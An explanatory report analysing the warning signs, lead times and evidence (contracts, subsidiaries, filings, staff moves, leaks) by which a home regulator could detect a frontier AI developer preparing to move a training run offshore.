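# Early warning signs that an AI developer is preparing to move training offshore

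## What does moving AI training offshore involve?

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it performs well on a very large set of examples. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the limit of current capability. These frontier developers rely mostly on data centres in the United States. Moving training offshore means starting a large training run abroad that the company would otherwise have done at home.

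Moving a training run offshore might let a developer keep training despite a pause, a licensing rule or a dispute with its government. The authorities in the country it is leaving (the home regulator) would want to learn of the plan early, and they have some chance of doing so because a run takes considerable physical and legal preparation.

### What a training run needs

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). A developer can do the first stage in one country and the second in another. If a pause began between the two stages, the developer would have a half-finished model and a reason to finish it elsewhere.

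The computing involved is large. Take, as a round figure for illustration, a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Assume that a real run gets 40% of that. Then 10^26 operations take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

That is 100,000 H100s for 29 days, or 30,000 for a little over three months. A larger run needs proportionally more chips or time, and developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments before the main run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because chips and methods improve during the run.

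The chips need a building with power and cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives the power demand of large AI data centres in gigawatts, but a single training run can use less. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, runs more than 220,000 Nvidia chips on about 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 30,000 chips would draw around 40 megawatts.

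A training cluster is a group of chips joined by a fast network, which they need because they constantly exchange results while working on the same model. With enough engineering, developers can spread a run over several clusters, but using a single large site is easier. The largest site in September 2024 had computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Clusters big enough for a 10^26 run are therefore no longer unusual.

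Someone has to pay for the move and sign the contracts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The signer can be the parent company, an existing subsidiary, or a new legal entity. A new entity becomes attractive when a government order binds the parent.

The developer also has to move files. A new run requires the training code and data. To continue an interrupted run, the developer also needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and the optimizer state, which is the extra numbers the training algorithm keeps for each parameter.

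Staff location is the most flexible part of the move. Technicians have to be on site to replace failed hardware, but the researchers who manage a training run can log in from another continent. Where the researchers are matters more legally than technically, because those who stay behind remain under the home regulator's jurisdiction.

### Three routes abroad

A developer can rent a foreign cluster that is already running, ship its current chips abroad, or build a new site there. These options differ mainly in how much of the necessary work someone else has already done.

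| Preparation | Rent a running cluster | Ship chips in use | Build a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Skips: the landlord has them | Needs an empty hall with power and cooling | Needs land, permits, power supply and construction |
| Chips and network | Skips: already installed | Skips buying chips; must reinstall and reconnect them | Must buy and install both |
| Money and contracts | A rental contract | Lease of the hall, freight, consent of the chips' owner | Financing, construction and supply contracts |
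| Legal entity | Can use an existing one | Usually needs an importer at the destination | Usually needs a local company |
| Code, data, any checkpoint | Needs them | Needs them | Needs them |
| Staff | Few on site; the rest can work remotely | Installation crew, then operators | Builders, then operators |

Every route needs money, staff and files, but only the files are the same whichever route the developer takes.

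Renting is by far the fastest route. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the capacity would arrive within the month. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, with a ramp-up over May and June, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Both companies are American and the chips stayed in Tennessee, so the deal did not move training offshore. It also depended on the owner having a second cluster to fall back on. But the engineering would have taken no longer if the building had been in another country.

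The three-month run worked out above would cost roughly $400 million, or about 4% of Anthropic's quarterly bill. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a tenth of that capacity would cost at most $125 million a month at SpaceX's rate.

Finding a large enough cluster abroad is harder than paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a great deal belongs to or is used by others. However, the Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States dominates data centre construction, so less compute is available abroad than the world total suggests. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a developer that rents from an American cloud company stays exposed to the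 US government, wherever the data centre is. A developer trying to avoid that exposure would therefore need to rent from a foreign company as well as move abroad, which narrows its options further.

A developer could move training offshore by shipping its chips abroad, but some leading developers don't own most of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At the end of 2025, a large part of Anthropic's capacity, equal to about 500,000 H100s, consisted of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips on an Amazon campus in Indiana. Moving those chips abroad would require Amazon's cooperation. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so shipping them abroad is a more realistic option.

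Shipping also delays training, because chips can't be used in transit. CoreWeave, a cloud company, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Redwood Research estimates that a departing frontier company would have to move millions of chips. That seems right for a company that also wants to do its research and serve its customers from abroad. Tens of thousands would be enough for a single training run of the size above, so a regulator that watches only for a full relocation could miss the smaller shipment.

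Building a new site requires nearly everything on the list. Getting power is often the slow part. A grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, according to Brookings, while some other governments offer quick permits, abundant energy and subsidies to attract these projects. Plans for large sites can also change. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is replacing a single ten-square-mile AI campus near Abu Dhabi with smaller, hardened sites in different places after Iran named the campus as a target. Spreading out the sites protects against drones but makes a single large training run harder.

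Building a new site offshore is too slow a response to an order that takes effect next month, so it suits a company that expects trouble some years ahead. However, a developer or its partners may also build a site offshore for ordinary business, and once that site is running, the developer can switch it to training at short notice.

### What does not count as relocation

Companies often go abroad, usually without moving their AI training. Relocating a headquarters moves the board and tax residence but need not move any chips. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its head office from China to Singapore in 2025. A company could also keep its head office in San Francisco and train its models in the Gulf.

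Sales offices and partnerships are harder to distinguish from a relocation, because they involve some of the same steps. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Preparing to move a training run offshore would involve foreign money, official meetings and talks with energy companies, but so does selling AI to a rich government.

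AI developers most often use foreign data centres to serve customers. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is called inference, and it benefits from being near the user because distance adds delay. No user is waiting during training, so it can happen almost anywhere. Many chips can do both jobs, though, so a data centre opened for inference may be able to train a model if its network is fast enough.

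A contract with a foreign supplier is weak evidence by itself that a developer is moving training offshore. Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale, a London firm, $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). A cluster's location also doesn't show who is using it, since customers reach many clusters remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions.

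Relocation differs from all of these because the developer's next large training run happens abroad when it would otherwise have happened at home. Whether it would have happened at home is a question about the developer's intentions, which customs forms and company registers don't record.

### Why a developer might want to go

The most direct motive for moving training offshore is an order to stop, and a bill now before the US Congress would create one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is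 running and has rules in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause has no fixed end, since it would last until the government had set up a department and written its rules. For a developer with rivals abroad, that uncertainty could be worse than a long pause with a known end date. But anyone who tries to circumvent the bill would face severe penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar do not specify in their summary whether the pause would apply to an American company's overseas subsidiary. The question may stay hypothetical for some time, because Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judges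 that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

A law that falls short of a pause could also be restrictive enough to make another country attractive. A political dispute could have the same effect. Redwood Research gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, while arguing that the US government could and probably would block any such departure.

The last motive is scarcity, which can drive a company abroad even without any conflict with the state. In the United States, developers may be short of power and permission to build. Some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and Brookings reports that statewide versions are advancing. In China, developers are short of chips, and some already train in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the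 computing capacity of the biggest American site. A regulator may not object to a company going abroad for electricity, but that company makes many of the same preparations as one going abroad to escape an order.

When a regulator notices a possible warning sign, it has to find out whether the ordinary explanation holds and, if it doesn't, issue an order that takes effect. Both are much harder after training starts. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips takes a month, and every checkpoint it produces is another copy of the model in a country where the home regulator's orders may have no force. A warning sign therefore needs to appear early enough for the regulator to check and act before training starts on the foreign cluster.

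## What makes a warning sign useful, and how is its lead time measured?

A warning sign is an observable event that is more likely if a developer is preparing to move training abroad than if it is not. A sign is more useful to the home regulator if it leaves more time to respond and if it should substantially change the regulator's estimate of whether the developer is preparing to move. Few signs do both, because the events that leave the most time are usually the easiest to explain innocently.

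### Usable warning

Lead time, T, runs from the moment anyone could first observe a sign to the earliest date on which the relocated run could start. The regulator doesn't get all of it. Detection delay, D, is the time that passes before the regulator learns of the event. Response time, R, is the time the regulator then needs to decide on an order and bring it into effect. What remains is the usable warning, W:

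W = T − D − R

As an invented example, suppose a developer signs a confidential contract for a foreign cluster eight months before the run could start, and the regulator learns of it from a company filing six months later. If an order takes three months, W is 8 − 6 − 3 = −1 month, so the order takes effect a month after training begins. Now suppose the developer ships equipment four months before the run, and customs officers pass the export declaration to the regulator within a week. W is 4 − 0.25 − 3 = 0.75 months, or about three weeks. The shipment is the more useful sign, even though it happens four months after the contract.

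A sign with a negative W can still be useful. An order that takes effect one month into a three-month run still stops most of the training, although the developer keeps the checkpoints it has already made. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that intelligence warnings in general fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure.

D also depends partly on luck. An employee may call the regulator next week, or nobody may call at all. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two rival countries and lets discoveries of cheating arrive at random, at a steady average rate. If the same holds for a relocation, the chance that the regulator learns of a sign in time to act is

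1 − e^(−(T − R) ÷ average D)

If the lead time is six months, the response time is three months and the detection delay averages three months, the average W is zero, but the regulator still has a 63% chance of learning in time. If the lead time is only four months, that chance falls to 28%.

Gan's test for a workable pause has much the same form as W > 0. A country must be able to detect a rival's secret advance and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. The time available can shrink even while both sides comply. In Gan's example, computing capacity doubles every six months, so a rival that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs only 8.6 months a year later. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach are fast enough at first but too slow by then. Lead times for relocation should shrink for a related reason. As large foreign clusters become more common,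 a developer has less to build.

Even unreliable detection can deter cheating. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery in time would make cheating unprofitable, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time at that rate.

### The critical path

A developer preparing a move can have its lawyers register a company while its engineers test a network and its finance team negotiates a lease. When tasks run in parallel like this, training can start only after the slowest one ends. When one task depends on another, as installing chips depends on having a hall with power, their durations add up. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, and its length is the shortest time the whole project can take.

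Suppose, again with invented durations, that a developer needs three months to negotiate for a foreign cluster, two months to hire technicians, one month to set up a local company and one week to copy its files. If it starts all four tasks at once, the training run can begin after three months. Hiring faster wouldn't bring that date forward. Cutting the negotiation to six weeks would bring it forward by only one month, because hiring would then be the slowest task.

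The negotiation is the slowest task and the only one that has to begin immediately. The developer can put off hiring for a month, registering the local company for two months and the copying until the final week without delaying the move, and a developer that wants to avoid attention has good reason to do so. Registering the company could therefore give the regulator anywhere from one to three months' lead time, and a cautious regulator would count on one. The negotiation is the most dependable source of early signs because the developer can't postpone it.

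Quick tasks tend to produce the last warning signs. Copying files is an extreme case. The developer can send its code and data early, but it needs the final checkpoint from any run still going on at home, because earlier checkpoints fall out of date as training continues.

A sign's lead time, T, can be estimated from the work that would remain when the sign appeared, by finding the longest sequence of tasks that must be done in order. T is shorter if the developer has already done the slow part. For example, a contract for a data center site may leave a year if the site is still a field, but only weeks if the chips are already installed and working.

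### Nuclear breakout time

Arms-control negotiators have made a similar calculation for Iran. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* defines breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. US Secretary of State John Kerry pledged that a deal with Iran would lengthen it from about two months to at least a year, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Another Washington Institute paper reports that the United States considered a year long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response. In the terms used here, the target for T matched an estimate of R.

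Critics thought that estimate too hopeful. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* predicted that governments would argue over whether the evidence was good, then over whether the violation was serious, before acting. It also predicted that Iran would advance in small steps that would each seem too minor for a confrontation. An AI developer could do the same by leasing a little capacity each quarter and moving its engineers a few at a time.

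Nuclear safeguards also show how much T depends on work already done. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that a country needs 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, and 3 to 12 months if it starts from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the country already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has assembled the non-nuclear parts. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Detecting and Blocking Iran's Nuclear Breakout* calculates that Iran could have eight warheads in half a year if it makes the explosives and electronics in parallel or has them in stock. A regulator should make the same cautious assumption, that the preparatory work is done, about a developer that already has foreign offices and contracts.

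When T is this short, slow detection can use up all of it. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, noted that the agency aimed to detect a diversion of bomb-ready material within one month, although a country could make the metal into components in 7 to 10 days. Even if governments responded instantly, W could be as low as minus three weeks. He added that both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

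Constant inspection can remove most of the detection delay. Before a March 2020 inspection report, NTI, a non-proliferation organisation, argued that Iran would be detected immediately if it rushed to a bomb using all its known facilities, because inspectors were there every day. AI has no equivalent inspectorate, so D is likely to be much larger for a relocated training run.

A relocation is also harder to time than a breakout. Inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate how much work it takes to enrich enough for a weapon. A developer can move training abroad in several ways, and it can skip most of the critical path by renting a running cluster. However, a home regulator has legal power over the company and its staff that inspectors never had over Iran, so it could respond much faster.

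### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A sign that leaves months of usable warning is still of little help if most developers show it every year. The base rate of a sign is how often it appears among developers that are not preparing to leave. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if a move is being prepared, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

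odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

This example starts with a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a developer is preparing a move. The regulator then learns of three signs, one after another. The starting estimate, shares and ratios in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Sign | Share of developers preparing a move that show it | Share of other developers that show it | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after this sign and those above it |
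|---|---|---|---|---|
| New foreign subsidiary | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Large foreign training contract | 50% | 10% | 5 | 5.7% |
| Export of optimizer state | 60% | 3% | 20 | 55% |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 1.2 × 5 × 20 = 120. The odds are then 120 to 99, so the final estimate is 120 ÷ 219, or about 55%.

The subsidiary and the contract raise the estimate only a little because most developers that have either one are not preparing a move. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 10 are preparing a move. Nine of those 10 open a foreign subsidiary, but so do more than 740 of the other 990. Five of the 10 sign a large foreign training contract, and so do 99 of the rest. If a regulator raised an alarm at every such contract, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

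The absence of a sign is also evidence, provided that the regulator would have seen the sign if it were there. On the same assumptions, 10% of developers preparing a move and 25% of the others open no subsidiary. That is a ratio of 0.4, so finding no new subsidiary would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.4%, a larger change than finding one would cause.

Some conspicuous preparations may be bargaining tactics. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) judged that, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran calibrated its breaches to gain leverage. A developer could likewise publicly tour foreign sites to win looser rules at home. Developers that intend to stay would then also make such tours, which lowers the likelihood ratio of this sign.

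A regulator needs a higher estimate to justify stronger action. A 6% chance may justify asking the developer what a contract is for, but would hardly justify blocking the contract. The developer's answer would also be new evidence.

### Signs that share a cause

A regulator can validly multiply likelihood ratios only if each ratio accounts for the signs already seen. Ordinary expansion abroad tends to produce a subsidiary, a contract and new staff together, so a regulator that treats them as independent signs counts the same evidence several times.

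If every developer with a large foreign contract hires staff abroad to manage it, whatever its reason for signing, then a regulator who knows about the contract learns nothing more from the hires. Suppose that 50% of developers preparing a move sign such a contract, and 10% of the others do, for a ratio of 5. Because all of them also hire, the same shares show both signs. The combined ratio is therefore still 5, and the estimate rises from 1% to 4.8%. Suppose also that 90% of developers preparing a move hire staff abroad, with or without a contract, and 30% of the others do, for a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios would give 15 and wrongly raise the estimate to 13%.

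The 55% in the table could contain the same error. A developer that adds a foreign training site but keeps training at home may also need to send optimizer state abroad. Among developers that already have a foreign training contract, those that are leaving might be only four times as likely to export optimizer state as those that are staying. The estimate would then be about 20%.

To avoid double counting, the regulator can ask how likely each new sign would be if the innocent explanation for the earlier ones were true. A developer that is simply growing would also hire people and register companies abroad, but it would have much less reason to give up leases at home or move a half-finished training run. Signs of withdrawal at home should therefore raise the estimated probability of a move offshore more than further signs of growth abroad.

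### Lessons from military warning

Military intelligence analysts face the same problem when they try to predict an attack. They list the steps an adversary would have to take before attacking, then look for evidence of each. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of why this is difficult. American officials had many signals of a coming Japanese attack, but they could not easily tell these from the mass of irrelevant and misleading information around them until after the attack.

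Cynthia Grabo explains in *Strategic Warning*, a study of timing published by the CIA, that major troop deployments and supply build-ups often begin weeks or months before an attack, and that armies can almost never hide the deployments completely. The final orders involve little visible activity, so the last few days can look quiet. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months and correctly judged that the Soviets could attack at any time after 1 August, but they had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August. A regulator may similarly be able to work out when a developer could start a training run abroad without learning the date it has chosen.

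Plans also slip. Grabo cites an analysis of 162 planned attack dates, in which about 44% of the attacks came late and 5% came early. Each delay makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. From November 1939, a German officer told the Dutch nearly every date Hitler set for invading them. After repeated postponements, the Dutch ignored the warning that proved right in May 1940. Data-centre projects slip too, and a regulator that predicts a start date and sees it pass may take the next warning less seriously.

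Waiting for certainty is just as risky. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session in which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unmistakable sign of war. It uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that relying on such a sign can have dire consequences. Each week a regulator spends looking for proof lengthens R.

Military analysts treat a very large build-up as strong evidence of intent, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. A large new cluster abroad is weaker evidence that an AI developer plans to move training offshore, because the developer may expect to use it only to serve customers. The cluster still shortens the lead time of every later sign.

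### Existing estimates for AI

There appears to be no published estimate of how long before a relocated training run each sign would show. The closest figure is in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that caps the size of training runs. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. A developer that has chips but no building would be in a similar position to that country. For a developer that rents a finished cluster, the lead time is probably shorter than four months.

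*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that proposals for verifying AI agreements focus more on keeping monitored sites within the rules than on finding hidden computing power. It estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would be well above that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tracking chips as more promising than searching for secret data centres. Chip tracking and data centre searches could both shorten D, but a regulator would still need to know T.

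The lead times below are therefore based on how long companies have taken to do comparable work, adjusted for what a developer may already have in place.

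## What do new foreign subsidiaries, company filings and staff moves reveal?

Registering a foreign company is one of the fastest steps in a relocation. In the UK it costs £100 online and usually takes no more than 24 hours, according to the guide *Set up a limited company*. The directors may first have to verify their identity, as *Register a company online* explains, but they can do that online too. Opening a bank account or getting a licence to sponsor foreign workers can take weeks, but the new company can sign a rental contract without waiting for either.

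Many developers wouldn't need a new company to move training offshore. If an existing subsidiary rents the foreign cluster, a regulator has no new registration to notice. Anthropic, for example, already has foreign offices. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*, an entry in the UK's public company register, dates its British subsidiary to 19 January 2023, and The Journal reports that it set up a European headquarters in Dublin in 2024.

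If an order binds the developer and everything it controls, the developer would want a company it doesn't formally own, perhaps one owned by friendly investors or former employees. The most important registration might therefore be under an unfamiliar name, with no recorded link to the developer.

### What company registers show

The UK register shows a new company's address, directors and main owners almost immediately, so a regulator that checks it weekly would find a new subsidiary within days. Some other countries' registers publish little more than a name and an agent's address.

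Finding out what the company does takes much longer. Anthropic's British subsidiary had until 30 September 2025 to file its accounts for 2024, so the public could have waited 20 months to learn about events in January 2024. According to City AM's *Anthropic*, those accounts showed that UK staff grew from six to 43 during the year and turnover from £5 million to £29.5 million. By April 2026 Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain, but its accounts for 2025 were not due until September, so a regulator relying on the 2024 accounts would have underestimated the workforce by more than three-quarters.

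The register also shows little about what the staff are working on. The subsidiary's registered activity is "business and domestic software development", which could describe a sales office, a research lab or a company running a training cluster. Total staff costs averaged almost £560,000 per employee in 2024, which suggests that some of them were researchers but doesn't show where the computers they used were.

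### What US filings add

Companies listed in the United States have to publish more than private ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, has published a share prospectus. OpenAI is still private, although Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s pledge to stay in California helped clear path* mentions a possible listing in 2027.

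A listed company's annual report includes a list of its subsidiaries and where each is incorporated. If Anthropic formed a subsidiary in January 2027, the list might not show it until about March 2028, 14 months later. One formed in December 2027 would appear after two or three months. The company can also omit minor subsidiaries if together they would fall below roughly 10% of the group's assets or income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash on hand before its listing at $131 billion. Foreign subsidiaries holding several billion dollars between them could therefore stay off the list.

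A subsidiary with chips can be an ordinary part of an AI developer's business, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's place of incorporation, a San Francisco address and Nasdaq as the only exchange, and its exhibits include a list of subsidiaries. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic can cover the rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. A regulator that found a new subsidiary with a large chip lease would have to consider that the developer might have created it for financial reasons.

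The Broadcom agreement took effect on 31 March 2026 and became public on 26 October, a delay of nearly seven months. Even then Anthropic had blacked out details such as the price per group of chips. SEC rules allow this for information that a company keeps private and considers immaterial to investors. (The SEC is the US markets regulator.)

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must disclose a material contract on a Form 8-K within four business days of signing, unless it made the contract in the ordinary course of business. A contract generally counts as ordinary if it is of a type that normally goes with the company's business, with exceptions such as a contract on which the business substantially depends. Renting computing power is ordinary business for an AI developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the $400 million needed to rent a cluster for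 the three-month run described earlier would add about 0.05%. Anthropic could probably sign that contract without filing an 8-K.

The other party to a deal may disclose it first. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) points out that Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 came to light in SpaceX's filing rather than Anthropic's own. A regulator should therefore also read the filings of large data-centre owners, although a private foreign owner would normally have nothing to file with the SEC.

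Form 8-K is more useful for detecting a developer's withdrawal from the United States than its expansion abroad, because ordinary growth rarely explains a withdrawal. A listed company must file the form within four business days of committing to close facilities or dismiss staff at a material cost. A developer that moves only one training run abroad could keep its American sites open and have no closures or layoffs to report.

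### Moving intellectual property, the parent company or cash

A developer can transfer its intellectual property, such as the rights to its training code and models, to a foreign subsidiary, which could then train and sell models without a licence from the parent. Such a transfer is stronger evidence of a planned move than incorporating the subsidiary, because the subsidiary would need those rights to operate independently.

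Tax planning is the usual innocent explanation for transferring rights to a foreign subsidiary. In 2010 Facebook transferred the rights to its business outside the United States and Canada to an Irish subsidiary, while its headquarters stayed in California. A regulator would want to know which rights had moved. Foreign sales rights to a finished product fit a tax plan, but a transfer of rights to an unfinished model and its training code is harder to explain that way.

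The company's directors, lawyers and auditors see such a transfer first. The US tax authority sees it when the company files its return. The return for a January 2027 transfer could arrive as late as October 2028, 21 months later. Confidentiality rules also limit what tax officials can pass on to other agencies.

Moving the parent company abroad is far more visible. A listed company would normally need its board and stockholders to approve the move, and it would have to publish the proposal first. Anthropic's founders could probably win the stockholder vote, because their holding company has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. They would also need the board's approval, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors.

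Tax is a less likely reason for moving a parent company abroad than for moving intellectual property. US law usually continues to tax an American company as American if it moves its parent abroad and keeps nearly all the same shareholders. A proposal to move the parent would therefore be strong evidence that the developer wanted to leave US jurisdiction. However, a developer can train abroad without moving its parent, so the absence of such a proposal offers little reassurance.

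California has negotiated advance notice from one developer, OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement, which concerns OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI promised to stay in the state, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Asianet Newsable adds that the attorney general will get at least three weeks' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit parent agrees to any major change in the company's structure or mission. Under such a duty, the regulator learns of a change before it happens. But OpenAI could keep its headquarters and structure in California and still rent a cluster in another country.

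Cash transfers are a weak sign that a developer is preparing a single training run abroad. The $400 million rental would take about 0.3% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand. The developer's bank would see the transfer immediately, but the home regulator would learn of it only if the bank found it suspicious or was under orders to report it. Listed companies often state in their quarterly reports how much cash their foreign subsidiaries hold, but a transfer made at the start of a quarter might not appear for four or five months, and it would be combined with money for salaries and offices. Moving the whole company abroad would be easier to notice. Redwood Research argues that a company trying to escape US control would have to move its money as well as its chips, staff and intellectual property, and would lose access to American banks.

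### Which staff moves matter

Frontier developers regularly hire abroad, mostly to serve customers. *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026), from the Irish investment agency IDA Ireland, describes plans for jobs in sales, engineering and finance by 2027 and an office six times the size of the old one. Anthropic's annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown elevenfold in a year, which is enough to explain the hiring. The announcement came about two weeks after President Trump said that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic, but companies rarely plan an office move of that size in a fortnight, so the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected.

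Share awards to foreign staff are just as ordinary. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reports that Anthropic granted hundreds of thousands of options and stock units through its Dublin operation. A developer moving its best engineers offshore might pay them the same way.

Only a small part of an AI developer's staff can run a large training cluster. This group includes engineers who split a model across thousands of chips, keep the network fast and restart the run when hardware fails. In a discussion that OpenAI released in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how many people it would take to retrain GPT-4, which was then two years old. Alex Paino, who had worked on the newer GPT-4.5, answered that five to ten could probably do it. GPT-4.5 had needed hundreds. A developer repeating a method it already knows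 could therefore manage with a very small team, while a run that uses new methods would need many more people.

A training team can work on an offshore run remotely, but its members have a stronger reason to leave the country if the law at home makes that work a crime, as the Sanders and Casar bill might. In that case, the team's move would be particularly informative.

Visa records are useful mainly to the destination country. Someone who moves there to work usually needs its permission, which in the UK often takes about three weeks for an applicant abroad. The home regulator would learn of the application only if the other government shared it. The United States has some records of its own, because employers must notify the immigration service when they stop employing someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Several notices about one training team in the same month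 would be unusual. But they would not cover American citizens, and a developer that kept the team on its US payroll might have nothing to report. Export rules can also apply when a company shares controlled technology with foreign staff, which gives officials another reason to ask who works where.

Job advertisements are public immediately, but their value as evidence depends on the job. An advertisement for a sales engineer in London is almost no evidence of offshore training. One for a training-infrastructure engineer there is slightly better evidence, although that person might spend every day logged in to a cluster in Indiana. An advertisement for engineers to connect thousands of training chips on site at a foreign data centre would be much stronger evidence. It would also give early warning, because filling such a post can take three to six months. A developer can avoid advertising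 by transferring its own engineers or relying on the landlord's technicians.

Individual departures are common at AI companies, and a listed company has to report only the departures of directors and top executives on Form 8-K. A regulator should look for several people from the same training team who leave within weeks of each other and start work in the same foreign country. Manus moved staff and its head office from China to Singapore, but a developer trying to avoid attention could have its engineers resign and join a company that appears unrelated.

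### Leaks and whistleblowers

An employee may know about a plan months before there is anything to find in a register. The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 0.2% chance of alerting the regulator in any given month. If 200 people know, the average detection delay is

1 ÷ (200 × 0.002) = 2.5 months.

If only 20 people know, the regulator takes an average of 25 months to learn. With a lead time of six months and a response time of three, as in the earlier example of random detection, the regulator has a 70% chance of learning in time if 200 people know, but only 11% if 20 do.

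Redwood Research thinks the government would almost certainly notice a company leaving the country, because the move would involve hundreds if not thousands of staff. This argument is convincing for a whole company, but a single training run on a rented cluster might involve only a few executives and lawyers and one engineering team, and it is far from certain that any of them would disclose it.

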